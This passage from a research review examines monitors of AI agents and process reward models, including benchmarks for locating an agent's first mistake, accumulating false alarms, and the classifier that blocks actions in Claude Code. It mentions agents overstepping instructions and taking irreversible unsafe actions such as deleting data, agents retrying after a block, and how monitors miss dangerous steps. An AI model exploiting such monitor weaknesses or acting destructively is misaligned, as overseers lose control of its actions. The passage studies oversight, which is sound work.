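Step length can't explain most of GPT-5-mini's increased strictness toward the end. The model under-rated steps of more than 200 characters by about 30 points, but these make up only 3% of the data. Even if all of them were in the last fifth, the model would still have under-rated the other steps there by more than 30 points. Step type explains more, but not everything, because the model became stricter toward the end with all six types. In the last fifth, it under-rated setup steps by 12 points and restatements by 44, with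 the other types in between.

Two features of the data limit what the result implies about long runs. The average solution has 6.6 steps, so the last fifth usually means the last step or two, not step 60. The filtered data also has far fewer errors than the original. Correct steps make up 91.3% of it, compared with 73.1% of PRM800K according to Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*. If more steps had been wrong, growing strictness would have reduced accuracy less.

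### Two ways to correct the strictness

LUCID's main correction is to tell the model, in its prompt, how its ratings differed from a sample of human labels, and then have it rate new steps. The prompt includes the overall bias ("You predict 83.1% of steps correct, but the true rate is 91.3%"), the bias for particular types of step, and a note that the model under-rates later steps. On 1,000 test steps, this cut false alarms from 144 to 76 and raised accuracy from 79.0% to 85.7%. The share of wrong steps caught changed little, from 21.4% to 20.2%. On a balanced sample of 84 wrong and 84 correct steps, accuracy rose only slightly, from 57.1% to 58.3%.

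The other correction is statistical and doesn't query the model again. The researchers train a set of small decision trees to predict the human label from GPT-5-mini's rating and the step's type, length and relative position. They split the data in half by problem and always predict labels for the held-out half, so the trees are never tested on problems they were trained on. They then replace the original ratings with the predictions and repeat the procedure. After two rounds, accuracy rose from 58.8% to 75.6% in the last fifth, but only from 84.2% to 86.1% in the first fifth.

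A rule that calls every step correct would score about 92% in the last fifth without finding a single error, so 75.6% is not strong evidence of a recovery. The correction mainly undoes excess strictness. GPT-5-mini's scores had drifted with depth, and a threshold that varies with position can counter that drift. It can't make the model better at telling good steps from bad, an ability the model mostly lacked even in the first fifth.

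A single correction for all depths also leaves some drift. When Murugaboopathy and colleagues tested the prompt method on steps from the second half of solutions, accuracy rose from 71.2% to 79.1%, but the model still under-rated those steps by 8.5 points. Feedback based only on early steps raised accuracy almost as much, to 78.8%, so the improvement came mostly from the general message to be less strict.

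### PRMs that accept wrong steps

Trained PRMs often make the opposite error and accept wrong steps. Agrawal and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the best PRM on DeltaBench, accepted 69.3% of the wrong steps in PRMBench, another PRM test set, and rejected fewer than 5% of the correct ones. (They call an accepted wrong step a false positive, but for a monitor meant to flag wrong steps, it is a miss.) Not every PRM has this bias. GenPRM-7B caught 73.9% of the wrong steps but accepted only 52.3% of the correct ones.

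Agrawal and colleagues blame the large majority of correct steps in the training data, combined with a cross-entropy loss that treats each step separately. Their alternative, PRISM, trains on pairs of a correct step and a wrong step that follow the same prefix. If r₊ and r₋ are the PRM's scores for the two, the loss is

L = − log σ(r₊ − r₋), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

The loss falls as the correct step's score rises above the wrong one's, so a PRM can't achieve a low loss by giving every step a high score. Human labels supplied about 26,000 such pairs. To get more, Agrawal and colleagues used later steps from the same solution as wrong continuations of an earlier prefix. For example, the correct roots of a quadratic equation don't belong directly after the first line of the derivation. This brought the total to about 220,000 pairs, and they trained the PRM on these in order of increasing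 difficulty.

PRISM reduced the share of wrong steps accepted from 69.3% to 47.1%, while the share of correct steps rejected rose to 12.7%. It had the better trade-off between the two errors as the threshold varied, so the improvement did not come only from being stricter. Extra data with the ordinary loss helped little, and 67.0% of wrong steps were still accepted.

Accepting wrong steps is especially harmful when a PRM selects the best of many solutions. Suppose a share p of the solutions is right, and the PRM accepts all of those plus a share α of the wrong ones. As the number of solutions grows, the chance of selecting a right one approaches p / (p + (1 − p)α). With p at 20% and α at 50%, that chance never exceeds one third, no matter how many solutions the model writes.

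The way PRISM creates wrong steps could cause a PRM to raise false alarms near the end of a solution. In a seven-step solution, the last step can serve as a wrong continuation at six earlier points, while the second step can do so at only one. A PRM might therefore learn to give low scores to any step that sounds like a conclusion. This is speculation, but breaking scores down by position would show whether it happens.

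### Which findings concern position

| Source | Result | What varied |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Critics declined, PRMs were steadier | Total length |
| Xu and colleagues | Path search declined, single-step judging mostly did not | Position, up to step 10 |
| Huang and colleagues | Generative judge declined with length and was weakest in the middle | Length and position |
| Huang and colleagues | Classifier was best near the end and less affected by length | Length and position |
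| Murugaboopathy and colleagues | GPT-5-mini became stricter | Relative position in short solutions |
| Zhu and colleagues | Retrieved examples improved a PRM | Neither |
| Agrawal and colleagues | PRMs accepted many wrong steps | Neither |

The results on position come from prompted models and a classifier that judges whole responses, not from PRMs trained to score steps. The one test of trained PRMs on long chains varied total length rather than step position, and most of those PRMs were so inaccurate that their stability is weak evidence. The main reason to think PRMs get worse at late steps is therefore that their training data contains few of them. This is plausible, but Huang and colleagues' classifiers did about equally well after training on short or long texts, which is a reason not to assume that the loss is large.

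## Inherited errors and the search for the first mistake

A late step can follow correctly from everything before it and still be part of a failure. *LongRCA Bench* describes a 223-step run in which a team of agents plans a three-day trip on a budget of $1,200. A search at step 72 returns nightly prices for places to stay, but from step 73 the accommodation agent records them as totals for two nights, listing one apartment at "$317 for 2 nights". At step 83 the agent recommends this apartment, at step 86 the planner allocates the money that seems to be left over, and a verifier approves the budget. Later the manager corrects an arithmetic error in the allowance for food and activities but keeps the $317. The two nights actually cost $634 and the flights cost $596, so these two expenses alone exceed the budget by $30.

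At step 86, a planner spends money that the notes list as available. To notice the problem, a monitor has to check a number that the planner took from much earlier in the run. Even the search result would not be enough to check it against, because it doesn't state whether the prices are per night. TravelPlanner, the benchmark that supplied the task, sets that rule. Inherited errors like this one can make late steps hard to judge even for a monitor that misses nothing in a long input.

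### Why mistakes come in clusters

Rahman and colleagues measured how often one mistake follows another. Their benchmark, TRAVERSE, contains 1,423 agent runs with 44,341 labeled steps from software engineering, computer use (work at a command line) and bioinformatics. A step counts as wrong if it is a decision that changes something, was mistaken given the evidence available at the time, and leads away from any path that could still solve the task. In software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%.

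The jump does not prove that mistakes cause further mistakes. Suppose 90% of runs are easy, with a 1% chance of a mistake at each step, and 10% are hard, with a 50% chance. No mistake in this invented example affects any other. Yet across all runs, the next step is wrong 3.6% of the time after a correct step and 42.5% of the time after a wrong one, almost the same as the real figures for software engineering.

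Better evidence of inheritance comes from the language models that sorted the mistakes into new ones and consequences of earlier ones. They classed only 35% of faulty actions, such as invalid or repeated commands, as new mistakes, compared with 69% of faulty reasoning. This is consistent with an agent forming a false belief and then issuing commands that fail because of it. The sorting is not very reliable, however. Two models agreed with a Cohen's κ of 0.64, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

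Most steps in a failed run are correct. In Rahman and colleagues' training data, failed runs average 7.5 wrong steps in computer use and 2.8 in software engineering, while runs in both domains average about 30 steps. The last step looked correct in 84.1% of failed runs in these two domains (the paper also reports this figure as 83.5%).

Part of that result follows from the labels. About 43% of failed runs have no single first mistake, and under the paper's definitions such a run has no wrong steps, so its last step always counts as correct. If the 84.1% includes these runs, the figure for the remaining failed runs is about 72%. Even at that rate, a monitor that read only the last step of a failed run would usually find no error.

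### Six judges on the same runs

Rahman and colleagues gave six models complete runs and asked for the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if there was none. The table shows the results on failed runs. The third column of figures is the second divided by the first.

| Judge | Software: failed runs flagged | Software: first mistake found | Software: found, as a share of flagged runs | Computer use: first mistake found |
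|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.6% | 26.8% | 38% | 29.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.0% | 21.9% | 27% | 32.3% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 73.6% | 19.1% | 26% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 66.2% | 17.9% | 27% | 27.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.1% | 12.1% | 19% | 32.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7% | 7.2% | 23% | 24.6% |

No judge found more than 32.3% of the first mistakes in either domain. Opus 4.6 scored only 7.2% on software, mainly because it reported no mistake in two thirds of the failed runs. When it did flag a run, it named the right step almost as often as GPT-5.5. In computer use, by contrast, every judge flagged at least 84% of the failed runs, so nearly all the misses came from naming the wrong step.

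The judges often picked a step close to the labeled one. GPT-5.5 came within three steps of it in 48.7% of failed software runs, more than twice as often as it picked the exact step. That may be accurate enough for someone debugging an agent.

### Training a small verifier

Rahman and colleagues tested whether a model can learn this skill by training Scout, a 4-billion-parameter verifier, on labeled runs from the two coding domains. They started from Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small open-weight reasoning model. They gave Gemini 3 Flash each run with its labels and had it explain why each step was right or wrong. They kept only the explanations whose verdicts matched every label, and trained Scout to write 1,904 of them from the run without the labels.

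In a second stage, reinforcement learning, Scout wrote four analyses of each run, and training made the analyses with above-average rewards more likely. For a failed run, the reward is

r = 0.7 · R_c · R_i + 0.3 · V,

where R_c is the share of correct steps that Scout leaves unflagged, R_i is the share of wrong steps that it flags, and V is 1 if it correctly judges that the run contains a mistake and 0 otherwise. For a run without mistakes, the product R_c · R_i is replaced by 1 if Scout flags nothing and by 0 if it flags anything.

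Suppose a failed run has 30 steps, of which 3 are wrong. If Scout flags nothing, R_i and V are both 0, and so is the reward. An average of R_c and R_i would give this useless analysis a step score of 0.5. If Scout flags all 30 steps, its reward is 0.3, all from the overall verdict. If it flags two of the wrong steps and one correct step, the reward is 0.7 × 26/27 × 2/3 + 0.3, or about 0.75.

This reward gives no extra weight to the first mistake. In a run with eight wrong steps, an analysis that misses only the first still earns 0.91 out of 1. Scout could therefore do well in training by flagging the consequences of a mistake, which may be easier to spot, while still placing the first mistake too late in the run.

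The published gains come from a different task, choosing among several attempts at the same problem. Scout estimates the probability that each attempt is correct, and the attempt with the highest estimate becomes the answer. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, this raised the success rate from 81.8% for a single attempt to 90.2%, compared with 84.3% when Gemini 3.1 Pro made the choice. The benchmark has 89 tasks, so the gain over a single attempt is seven or eight tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the rate rose from 75.6% to 78.0%, but selecting with Gemini 3 Flash gave 77.4%, three fewer tasks out of 500. On BixBench, the bioinformatics benchmark, which Scout was not trained on, the rate rose from 50.1% to 53.2%.

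A verifier can pick the better of two runs without identifying where the worse one went wrong. Rahman and colleagues state that Scout also locates first mistakes better than the much larger judges, and they describe a test on 258 held-out runs. But they do not report Scout's accuracy on that test in their text or results tables, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

### High step scores with a misplaced first error

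A monitor can label most steps correctly and still miss the first error. In *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), experts labeled 8,509 steps as effective, neutral or wrong, across 1,000 runs by agents that search the web, call tools or serve customers. After an error, the steps that depend on it also count as wrong until the agent corrects the error or moves on to an unrelated part of the task. The best of 20 models, Gemini 3 Flash with extended thinking, labeled 81.6% of steps correctly but was right about the first error in only 65.8% of runs.

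The labeling rule creates part of this gap. Suppose a 12-step run goes wrong at step 5 and every later step depends on the error. A model that flags every step from step 6 onward labels 11 of the 12 steps correctly, for a step accuracy of 92%, but gets no credit for finding the first error. Fan and colleagues suggest that a cascade of errors makes the first one harder to recognize than the later ones. That may be true, but the difference between the two scores does not establish it.

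The 65.8% is also not comparable with the judges' results on TRAVERSE. That figure includes runs without errors, which count as successes if the model flags nothing. The runs are short as well, averaging 2.7 to 15.8 steps depending on the task set and whether the agent succeeded.

Fan and colleagues also tested whether a judge does better when it carries earlier errors forward into its evaluation of later steps. The judge chose among eight attempts at each question from GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks. When the researchers told the judge to evaluate each step independently instead, the success rate fell from 64.2% to 50.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2 with thinking and from 58.5% to 52.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. For DeepSeek-V3.2 without thinking, it rose from 49.1% to 52.8%. These percentages are consistent with a test of 53 tasks, so the changes would be seven, three and two tasks. Changes this small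 are at most a hint that stronger judges benefit from keeping track of what depends on an earlier mistake.

### Tracing a failure back to its root

The runs in LongRCA Bench are much longer, averaging 156 steps. All 1,140 runs failed, and each has a label marking the root. The root is the earliest step that introduced an error that contributed to the failure and that the agents had not repaired by the end. If an agent carries out a wrong instruction, the root is the step that gave the instruction. The median number of steps after the root is 48, and 28.4% of the runs have more than 100.

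The researchers compared five existing methods, all using DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Reading the whole log in one prompt identified the exact root in 7.6% of runs. ECHO, which condenses the log at several levels of detail and has several analysts vote, did best of the five at 13.2%.

The researchers' own method, RCTA, reached 24.1%. It first divides the log into segments of at most 80 new steps, and the model summarizes each segment and lists suspicious steps. Another call to the model combines the summaries into an outline of the run. A program then retrieves the original text of up to 80 suspicious steps, along with earlier instructions between agents where the log contains them. In the final call, the model compares these steps with the instructions and decides whether an agent introduced the error or only carried out a mistaken instruction.

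In a test on 200 runs, the text this method retrieved contained the root in 63.0% of the runs, but the model identified it in only 28.0%. The root was missing from the final call's input in more than a third of the runs, and when it was present, the model chose a different step more than half the time.

Including the earlier instructions seems to help when the fault lies in them. In 41 runs where the root was an instruction, accuracy fell from 51.2% to 24.4% when the researchers left the added instructions out. In 39 other runs that contained instructions but had their root elsewhere, accuracy was 28.2% with or without them. This supports the idea that a monitor needs access to the premise behind a step, although the comparison is small and exploratory. Across all 200 runs, removing any one of the method's four components made no statistically significant difference. Accuracy also varied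 between repetitions, with three attempts on the same 30 runs giving 26.7%, 30.0% and 43.3%.

A stronger model helped the one-prompt approach more than it helped RCTA. On the 200 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol found 17.0% of the roots when it read the whole log in one prompt, compared with 7.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With RCTA, GPT-5.6 Sol found 30.0% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash found 27.0%.

Judges may also blame the place where an error becomes visible. Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Who Broke the System?*, using the Who&When set of failed multi-agent runs. The agents that judges most often wrongly blamed included those that verify results or browse the web, where earlier mistakes tend to surface. But these agents also cause many of the real failures, so a judge that simply named common culprits would produce the same pattern.

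The experiment with instructions measures lateness more directly. In runs whose root was an instruction, 60% of the model's answers came after the root when the earlier instructions were missing, and the average answer was 32 steps too late. Including the instructions reduced these figures to 40% and 24 steps.

### First mistakes in longer runs

Rahman and colleagues conclude that the length of a run, not its domain, makes the first mistake hard to find, but their main comparison can't separate the two. The best judge found 63.2% of first mistakes in bioinformatics, where failed runs average 12 steps, but that domain has only 38 failed runs and involves different work. The pattern reverses between the two coding domains, where all six judges did better on computer-use runs than on software runs, even though failed computer-use runs are longer on average (35 steps against 28).

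The paper cites "Extended Data Fig. X", a placeholder, for the effect of length within a single domain, and no figure in its appendix plots accuracy against length. The claim is also partly about the distance between the judge's answer and the labeled step, which grows with length even for random guesses. The claim may be right, but the paper currently presents no data to support it.

Fan and colleagues compare runs within each of their four task sets. On the longest quarter of the runs, accuracy on the first error was 10.8 to 21.7 points lower, depending on the model, while step accuracy was 3.8 to 13.5 points lower. Gemini 3 Flash lost fairly little accuracy with extended thinking and much more without it, as did Opus 4.6 in Martin and Roger's tests. However, failed runs are longer than successful ones in three of the four task sets, so the longest quarter probably contains fewer error-free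 runs, which a judge gets right by flagging nothing.

LongRCA Bench has the most data on length, and the decline in accuracy there is large but uneven. The table shows how often three of its methods found the exact root.

| Steps in the run | Number of runs | Whole log in one prompt | ECHO | RCTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–63 | 290 | 21.4% | 27.9% | 34.8% |
| 64–129 | 211 | 6.2% | 11.4% | 18.5% |
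| 130–172 | 212 | 2.8% | 7.1% | 21.2% |
| 173–220 | 215 | 0.9% | 7.9% | 18.6% |
| 221–728 | 212 | 1.9% | 6.1% | 23.6% |

All six methods scored lower on every group of longer runs than on the shortest group. Random guesses are less likely to be right in longer runs, but this explains little of the drop, since they are rarely right even in a 50-step run. RCTA shows no steady trend beyond 63 steps, as it scored higher on the longest runs than on runs of 64 to 129 steps.

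The sharp drop after the shortest group may come largely from a change of task. The two sources with the shortest runs, VitaBench (service tasks such as bookings) and WebArena (work on websites), together contribute 285 runs, so they probably make up most of the shortest group. Reading the log in one prompt found 19.4% of the roots in VitaBench and 16.9% in WebArena, compared with 4.5% in TravelPlanner, which supplies 60% of the benchmark.

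Comparisons within one source avoid this problem. When TravelPlanner runs were split into thirds by amount of text, the one-prompt method found 10.1% of the roots in the shortest third and 1.3% in the longest. In VitaBench, it found 38.9% and 11.1%. All six methods found a smaller share of roots in the longest third than in the shortest in both sources, but the results for software repair and WebArena varied by method. The number of steps after the root had no consistent effect. In VitaBench, for example, every method did best when that number was in the middle range.

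More text therefore seems to make the root error harder to find in at least some kinds of task, although the runs with more text may also have been harder to diagnose for other reasons. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) also reports, in a test separate from *LongRCA Bench*, that the average accuracy of seven models fell as runs got longer.

Xia and colleagues found that accuracy fell with length in the hand-crafted runs of Who&When but showed no clear trend in the algorithm-generated runs. Their system, AgentLocate, has a judge propose a step and three evaluators review it, then fine-tunes the judge on the evaluators' feedback. Using Qwen2.5-7B, it found the right step in 36%, 30%, 40% and 45% of the algorithm-generated runs, from the shortest group to the longest. In the hand-crafted runs, the figures were 50%, 17%, 0% and 0%.

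Neither result is strong evidence. The algorithm-generated runs have at most ten steps, and the length groups are divided at points between 2,000 and 2,900 tokens, so the runs varied little in length and a trend had little room to appear. The hand-crafted runs vary much more in length, but the percentages imply about six runs per group. AgentLocate found the step in three of the six shortest runs, one of the next six and none of the remaining twelve.

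### Annotators who blame different steps

People often disagree about where a run went wrong. For LongRCA Bench, 294 runs had more than one annotator, which gave 310 pairs of labels. The two annotators chose the same step in 40.3% of pairs and steps more than 20 apart in 38.1%. When both blamed the same agent, they agreed on the step 59.0% of the time, but when they blamed different agents, the median distance between their choices was 42 steps. Their disagreements were mostly about what had caused the failure, so accepting answers a few steps from the label would not solve the problem.

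The trip-planning run shows how arbitrary an exact label can be. The annotated root is step 73, where the agent first misreads a nightly price, but that price is for an apartment the team didn't choose. The apartment they chose enters the notes at step 74. The accommodation agent recorded both apartments in the same output, yet a monitor that named step 74 would score zero. The benchmark's official checker had also failed the run for other reasons, without testing the budget.

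Two experts settled the disagreements, and the researchers reviewed every run again and discarded 60 of 1,200. But only one person annotated 747 of the 1,041 runs in the main round. If the runs with several annotators are typical, a second person would have named a different step in more than half of those 747. Agreement between people was only 40.3%, which makes a score of 24.1% look less poor. RCTA's lead in exact-step accuracy does not seem to depend on the choice of annotator. The researchers rescored the 294 runs with several annotators 10,000 times, using randomly chosen human labels, and RCTA came first every time, although the order of the other methods occasionally changed.

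The other two benchmarks report higher agreement. Fan and colleagues' annotators gave the same label to 89.1% of steps. Cohen's κ corrects such a figure for chance:

κ = (p − e) / (1 − e),

where p is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected by chance. Their κ of 0.767 implies that e is about 53%, since many steps fall into the same category. Rahman and colleagues report a κ of 0.73 for the position of the first mistake.

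These figures measure different things, and the annotators worked under different conditions. Most runs in the other two benchmarks are much shorter than those in LongRCA Bench. Fan and colleagues also showed their annotators labels from three language models, which could have made their answers more alike. When a separate group labeled 100 runs without these suggestions, its labels matched the originals for 84.1% of steps, so the effect seems modest.

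If annotators disagree more about long runs, the labels for those runs are noisier, and measured accuracy will fall with length even for a monitor that has not become worse. Reporting annotator agreement separately for each length group would show whether disagreement grows with length.

### Diagnosis after a run and detection during it

In the main tests above, the judge diagnoses a run after it has finished. Every run in LongRCA Bench and Who&When is a failure, so there is always a mistaken step to find. A prefix monitor runs while the agent is still working. It must decide at each step whether to raise an alarm, before the outcome is known, and usually nothing is wrong.

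Some labels can't serve as targets for such a monitor. In LongRCA Bench, whether a step counts as the root depends on whether the agents later repair the error, which no one can know at the time. In the trip-planning run, a monitor at step 73 would also need the pricing rule from another source. Rahman and colleagues' labels are better suited to detection because they don't rely on hindsight.

Even a monitor that reproduced those labels perfectly would interrupt many runs that were going to succeed. Labeled mistakes appear in 44% of the software runs that solved their task and 23% of the successful computer-use runs. The agents recovered, often because a failing test or an error message alerted them. An operator would have to decide whether an alarm at every mistake is worth the interruptions.

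Exact-step accuracy is a poor measure for detection because a late alarm can still be useful. In failed TRAVERSE runs, an average of about 9 steps follow the first mistake in software engineering and 21 in computer use. A monitor that raises an alarm five steps late gets no credit for exact-step accuracy, but it could still prevent much of the wasted work. The delay matters far more when the agent does something irreversible. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their runs, mostly overwritten files and deleted data, and judged 75% of them irreversible. They found that 54% were in steps labeled correct, because the labels concern progress on the task and not safety. A verifier that learns from these labels, as Scout does, may learn to let such actions pass.

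Two studies tested a mode that resembles detection: the judge reads a growing prefix and stops at the first step it considers wrong. On LongRCA Bench, this mode found the root error in 5.3% of runs, compared with 7.6% when the judge read the whole log in one prompt. AgentLocate with Qwen2.5-7B did better in this mode on the hand-crafted runs, finding the faulty step in 9 of 24 runs instead of 4. All of these runs had failed, so neither result measures how often the judge would have interrupted a successful one.

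An alarm also has to lead to a correction. In Rahman and colleagues' data, agents that noticed their first mistake were hardly more likely to solve the task than agents that didn't. In software engineering, both groups solved 76% of tasks. In computer use, agents that noticed the mistake solved 18%, and the others solved 16%. A warning to the agent may therefore achieve little unless it identifies the false premise or an operator can restore the state from before the mistake. *LongRCA Bench* lists the effect of such warnings and interventions on task success as untested.

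## How error rates accumulate over many steps and rare long runs

A monitor can become less reliable on long runs without getting worse at judging steps. The classifier that reviews actions in Claude Code may judge steps equally well throughout a session. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each had to approve or reject a clearly dangerous command in the middle of a coding session. The testers rejected about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate did not change with session length. But a longer session still gives it more chances to block a harmless action by mistake.

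### Many small chances of a false alarm

Suppose a monitor wrongly flags each good step with probability f, independently of the other steps, and one flagged step is enough to flag the run. The monitor then flags a clean run of n steps with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If errors are independent and the per-step false positive rate f is 0.5%, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless run is 9.5% over 20 steps and 63% over 200. Keeping that chance to 2% over 200 steps requires an f of about 0.01%, fifty times lower. The table also includes two measured rates from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The classifier's fast first stage flags 8.5% of harmless actions, and a second stage, which reasons about the flagged actions, reduces this to 0.4%.

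| False-positive rate per step | 20 steps | 200 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5% (first stage alone) | 83% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 9.5% | 63% | 99.3% |
| 0.4% (both stages) | 7.7% | 55% | 98.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 2.0% | 9.5% |

Errors accumulate in the same way for PRMs, but their error rates are much higher. The 7B Qwen PRM that Agrawal and colleagues tested accepts 95.36% of correct steps. If its errors were independent, it would accept every step in 62% of flawless ten-step solutions and 24% of flawless thirty-step ones.

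*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) tested prefix monitors, which gave a verdict at every step, and a single alarm was enough to flag the whole reasoning trace. Fable 5 correctly passed 96.7% of the clean traces, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed only 17.8%. The prefix monitors' mean balanced accuracy was 61.4%, slightly below the 63.7% for monitors that read the whole trace at once. Accumulated errors may explain that gap, but so could the fact that the prefix monitors didn't have access to later steps.

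False alarms can also inflate run-level recall. In a 200-step run with one bad step, a monitor that never recognizes bad steps but flags 0.5% of good ones would still flag the run 63% of the time. A rise in run-level recall with length is therefore hard to interpret without the false-positive rate on clean runs of the same length.

If only 1% of 200-step runs contain a bad step, then at this false-positive rate fewer than 2% of flagged runs would be bad, even if the monitor caught every bad run. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that, across mainstream safety monitors, 39.4% to 57.9% of alarms were on safe runs. Bad runs are probably rarer in ordinary use than in safety test sets, which would raise that share.

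Misses also accumulate when each one can do harm. If a classifier blocks 89% of dangerous actions and a run contains five, at least one gets through 44% of the time, assuming independence. But if a reviewer needs only one alarm to investigate the run, a run with five dangerous actions is easier to catch than a run with one.

### Errors that come in groups

In practice, a monitor's errors are rarely independent. A harmless but unusual tool may set off the monitor every time the agent uses it. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for turning step scores into alarms that allows for complex dependencies between the scores in a run.

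In an invented example, 5% of clean runs contain something that makes the monitor flag 10% of their steps, and it never flags anything in the other runs. The average rate per step is still 0.5%, but the monitor flags only 4.4% of 20-step runs and 5.0% of 200-step runs, because the extra alarms in longer runs mostly occur in runs it has already flagged. If the average rate per step is f, the share of n-step runs flagged can be anywhere from f to nf (or 100%, if nf is higher). Finding where a monitor falls in that range requires testing it on whole clean runs.

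Grouped errors do more harm under a rule that counts alarms. In Claude Code, the agent normally responds to a block by trying another way to proceed, and the session stops only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. If false blocks were independent and hit 0.4% of actions, three in a row would almost never happen. But if the classifier also blocked half of the retries after a false block, a quarter of false blocks would grow into a streak of three, so 0.1% of new actions would start one. Over 1,000 new actions, the chance that a streak stops the session would be 63%.

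Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto include a block, which is consistent with either picture. If each action had an independent 0.4% chance of a false alarm, about 10% of 26-action sessions would include one. Claude Code sessions in *TraceDance* (2026), which builds tests from real agent logs, average 52.4 tool calls, but the classifier doesn't check many calls, such as file reads. Some of Gusto's blocks were also presumably correct.

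### The cost of a stricter threshold

An operator can reduce false alarms on long runs by requiring stronger evidence to flag each step, but this also lowers recall. Suppose the monitor's scores for good and bad steps follow bell curves of equal width, and it catches 90% of bad steps at a false-positive rate of 0.5%. Cutting that rate to 0.01%, as the 200-step example requires, would lower recall to about 56%.

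Claude Code's second stage involves the same tradeoff, though it adds reasoning rather than only moving a threshold. It cuts false blocks from 8.5% to 0.4%, but the share of missed actions rises from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions.

Sadhuka and colleagues set the threshold using whole runs that ended in a correct answer. They record the most suspicious value each run reached at any step, then place the threshold so that only the permitted share of these runs would cross it. Using each run's most suspicious value accounts for dependence between steps and for the extra chances a long run has to reach a suspicious value. The table shows results on HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, with a permitted false-alarm rate of 40%.

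| Method | Successful runs flagged | Unsuccessful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Raw step scores with a cutoff of 0.4 | 60% | 84% |
| Same scores, threshold set on whole runs | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

The second method keeps false alarms well within the limit but misses most of the failures. E-valuator recovers much of the lost recall by using the whole sequence of scores instead of the single worst one. After each step it estimates

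M(t) = (probability of the scores so far in unsuccessful runs) / (probability of the scores so far in successful runs),

and raises an alarm when M(t) crosses the threshold. Several mildly suspicious scores can thus add up to an alarm, and one bad score amid many good ones may not be enough.

*ConfGuard* (2026), which monitors AI agents for predictive maintenance, also exceeded its 5% limit on false abstentions when the threshold came from individual windows of data, but met the limit when the threshold came from whole trajectories. Controlling run-level errors doesn't guarantee good recall, though. *CURA* (2026), an alarm for agents that operate a computer, caught 49.3% of failed runs at a 10% false-positive rate.

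A run-level limit can also hide a high false-alarm rate on long runs, because it applies to the average over runs of all lengths. If a tenth of clean runs are long, a monitor can flag 20% of the long ones and none of the others and still meet a 2% limit. An operator who cares about long runs needs a separate limit for them.

### Product, minimum and average

People who use PRMs to choose among several solutions need one score per solution. They can multiply the step scores, take the lowest, or average them. The table applies all three rules to invented runs in which every good step scores 0.98 and a bad step scores 0.10.

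| Run | Product | Minimum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 good steps | 0.668 | 0.98 | 0.980 |
| 19 good steps, 1 bad | 0.068 | 0.10 | 0.936 |
| 200 good steps | 0.018 | 0.98 | 0.980 |
| 199 good steps, 1 bad | 0.002 | 0.10 | 0.976 |

The product ranks the flawless 200-step run below the flawed 20-step one. The average has the opposite weakness, since one bad step among 200 hardly changes it. The minimum is unaffected by length in this example only because every good step has the same score. Real scores vary, so a longer run is more likely to contain an unusually low one. A run's minimum falls below a threshold whenever any step's score does, so flagging runs by their minimum lets false alarms accumulate as before.

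How step scores should be combined also depends on what they estimate. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) considers multiplying scores acceptable if each one is the probability that its step is correct. PRMs trained on sampled continuations instead estimate the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. If that chance stays at 80% through a 20-step solution, the product of the scores is about 1%. For such PRMs, the last score worked significantly better than the product or the minimum.

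In practice, how step scores are combined often makes little difference. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used a PRM to pick one of 16 solutions to questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 domains. For each of the five models that wrote the solutions, the product and the minimum gave accuracies within half a point of each other, and the average trailed the minimum by 0.3 to 2.5 points. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) found the average slightly ahead but adopted the minimum, because a single error invalidates a proof. These tests compare solutions to the same question, which are probably similar in length, so they are weak evidence about an alarm that must use one threshold for runs of both 20 and 400 steps.

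Multiplying step scores can also favor solutions that omit steps, since removing a factor below 1 raises the product. In *StrictPRMBench*, Zheng (2026) deleted one step from a solution, scored it again and put it back among 32 candidates. The deletion changed which solution was selected more often under the product than under the geometric mean (the T-th root of the product, for T steps) in all 14 combinations of scoring model and test set, by 9.6 percentage points on average. But with a Qwen PRM and unedited solutions, the two rules were about equally accurate. Selecting by either rule gave a right answer on 447 of 500 grade-school problems. On 500 harder problems, selecting by the product gave 372 right answers and selecting by the geometric mean gave 369.

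### The linear-growth theorem

Lee and colleagues also prove that the error of a step-scoring model grows with the length of the solution. They assume that a solution is right only if every step is, so the probability f that a solution with T steps is right is

f = u(1) × u(2) × … × u(T),

where u(t) is the probability that step t is correct if all earlier steps are. The PRM has an estimate û(t) for each factor and multiplies the estimates. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the total log-error is

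Δ = δ(1) + δ(2) + … + δ(T), with δ(t) = log û(t) − log u(t).

Each δ(t) consists of a systematic part and random noise ξ(t) that averages zero for a given solution. The theorem makes three assumptions about the noise:

- Its variance, averaged over the steps, is at least σ², which is greater than zero.
- Noise at steps more than k apart is uncorrelated, and the covariance between closer steps is never below −ρ.
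- σ² is greater than 2kρ, so errors at neighboring steps can't cancel out completely.

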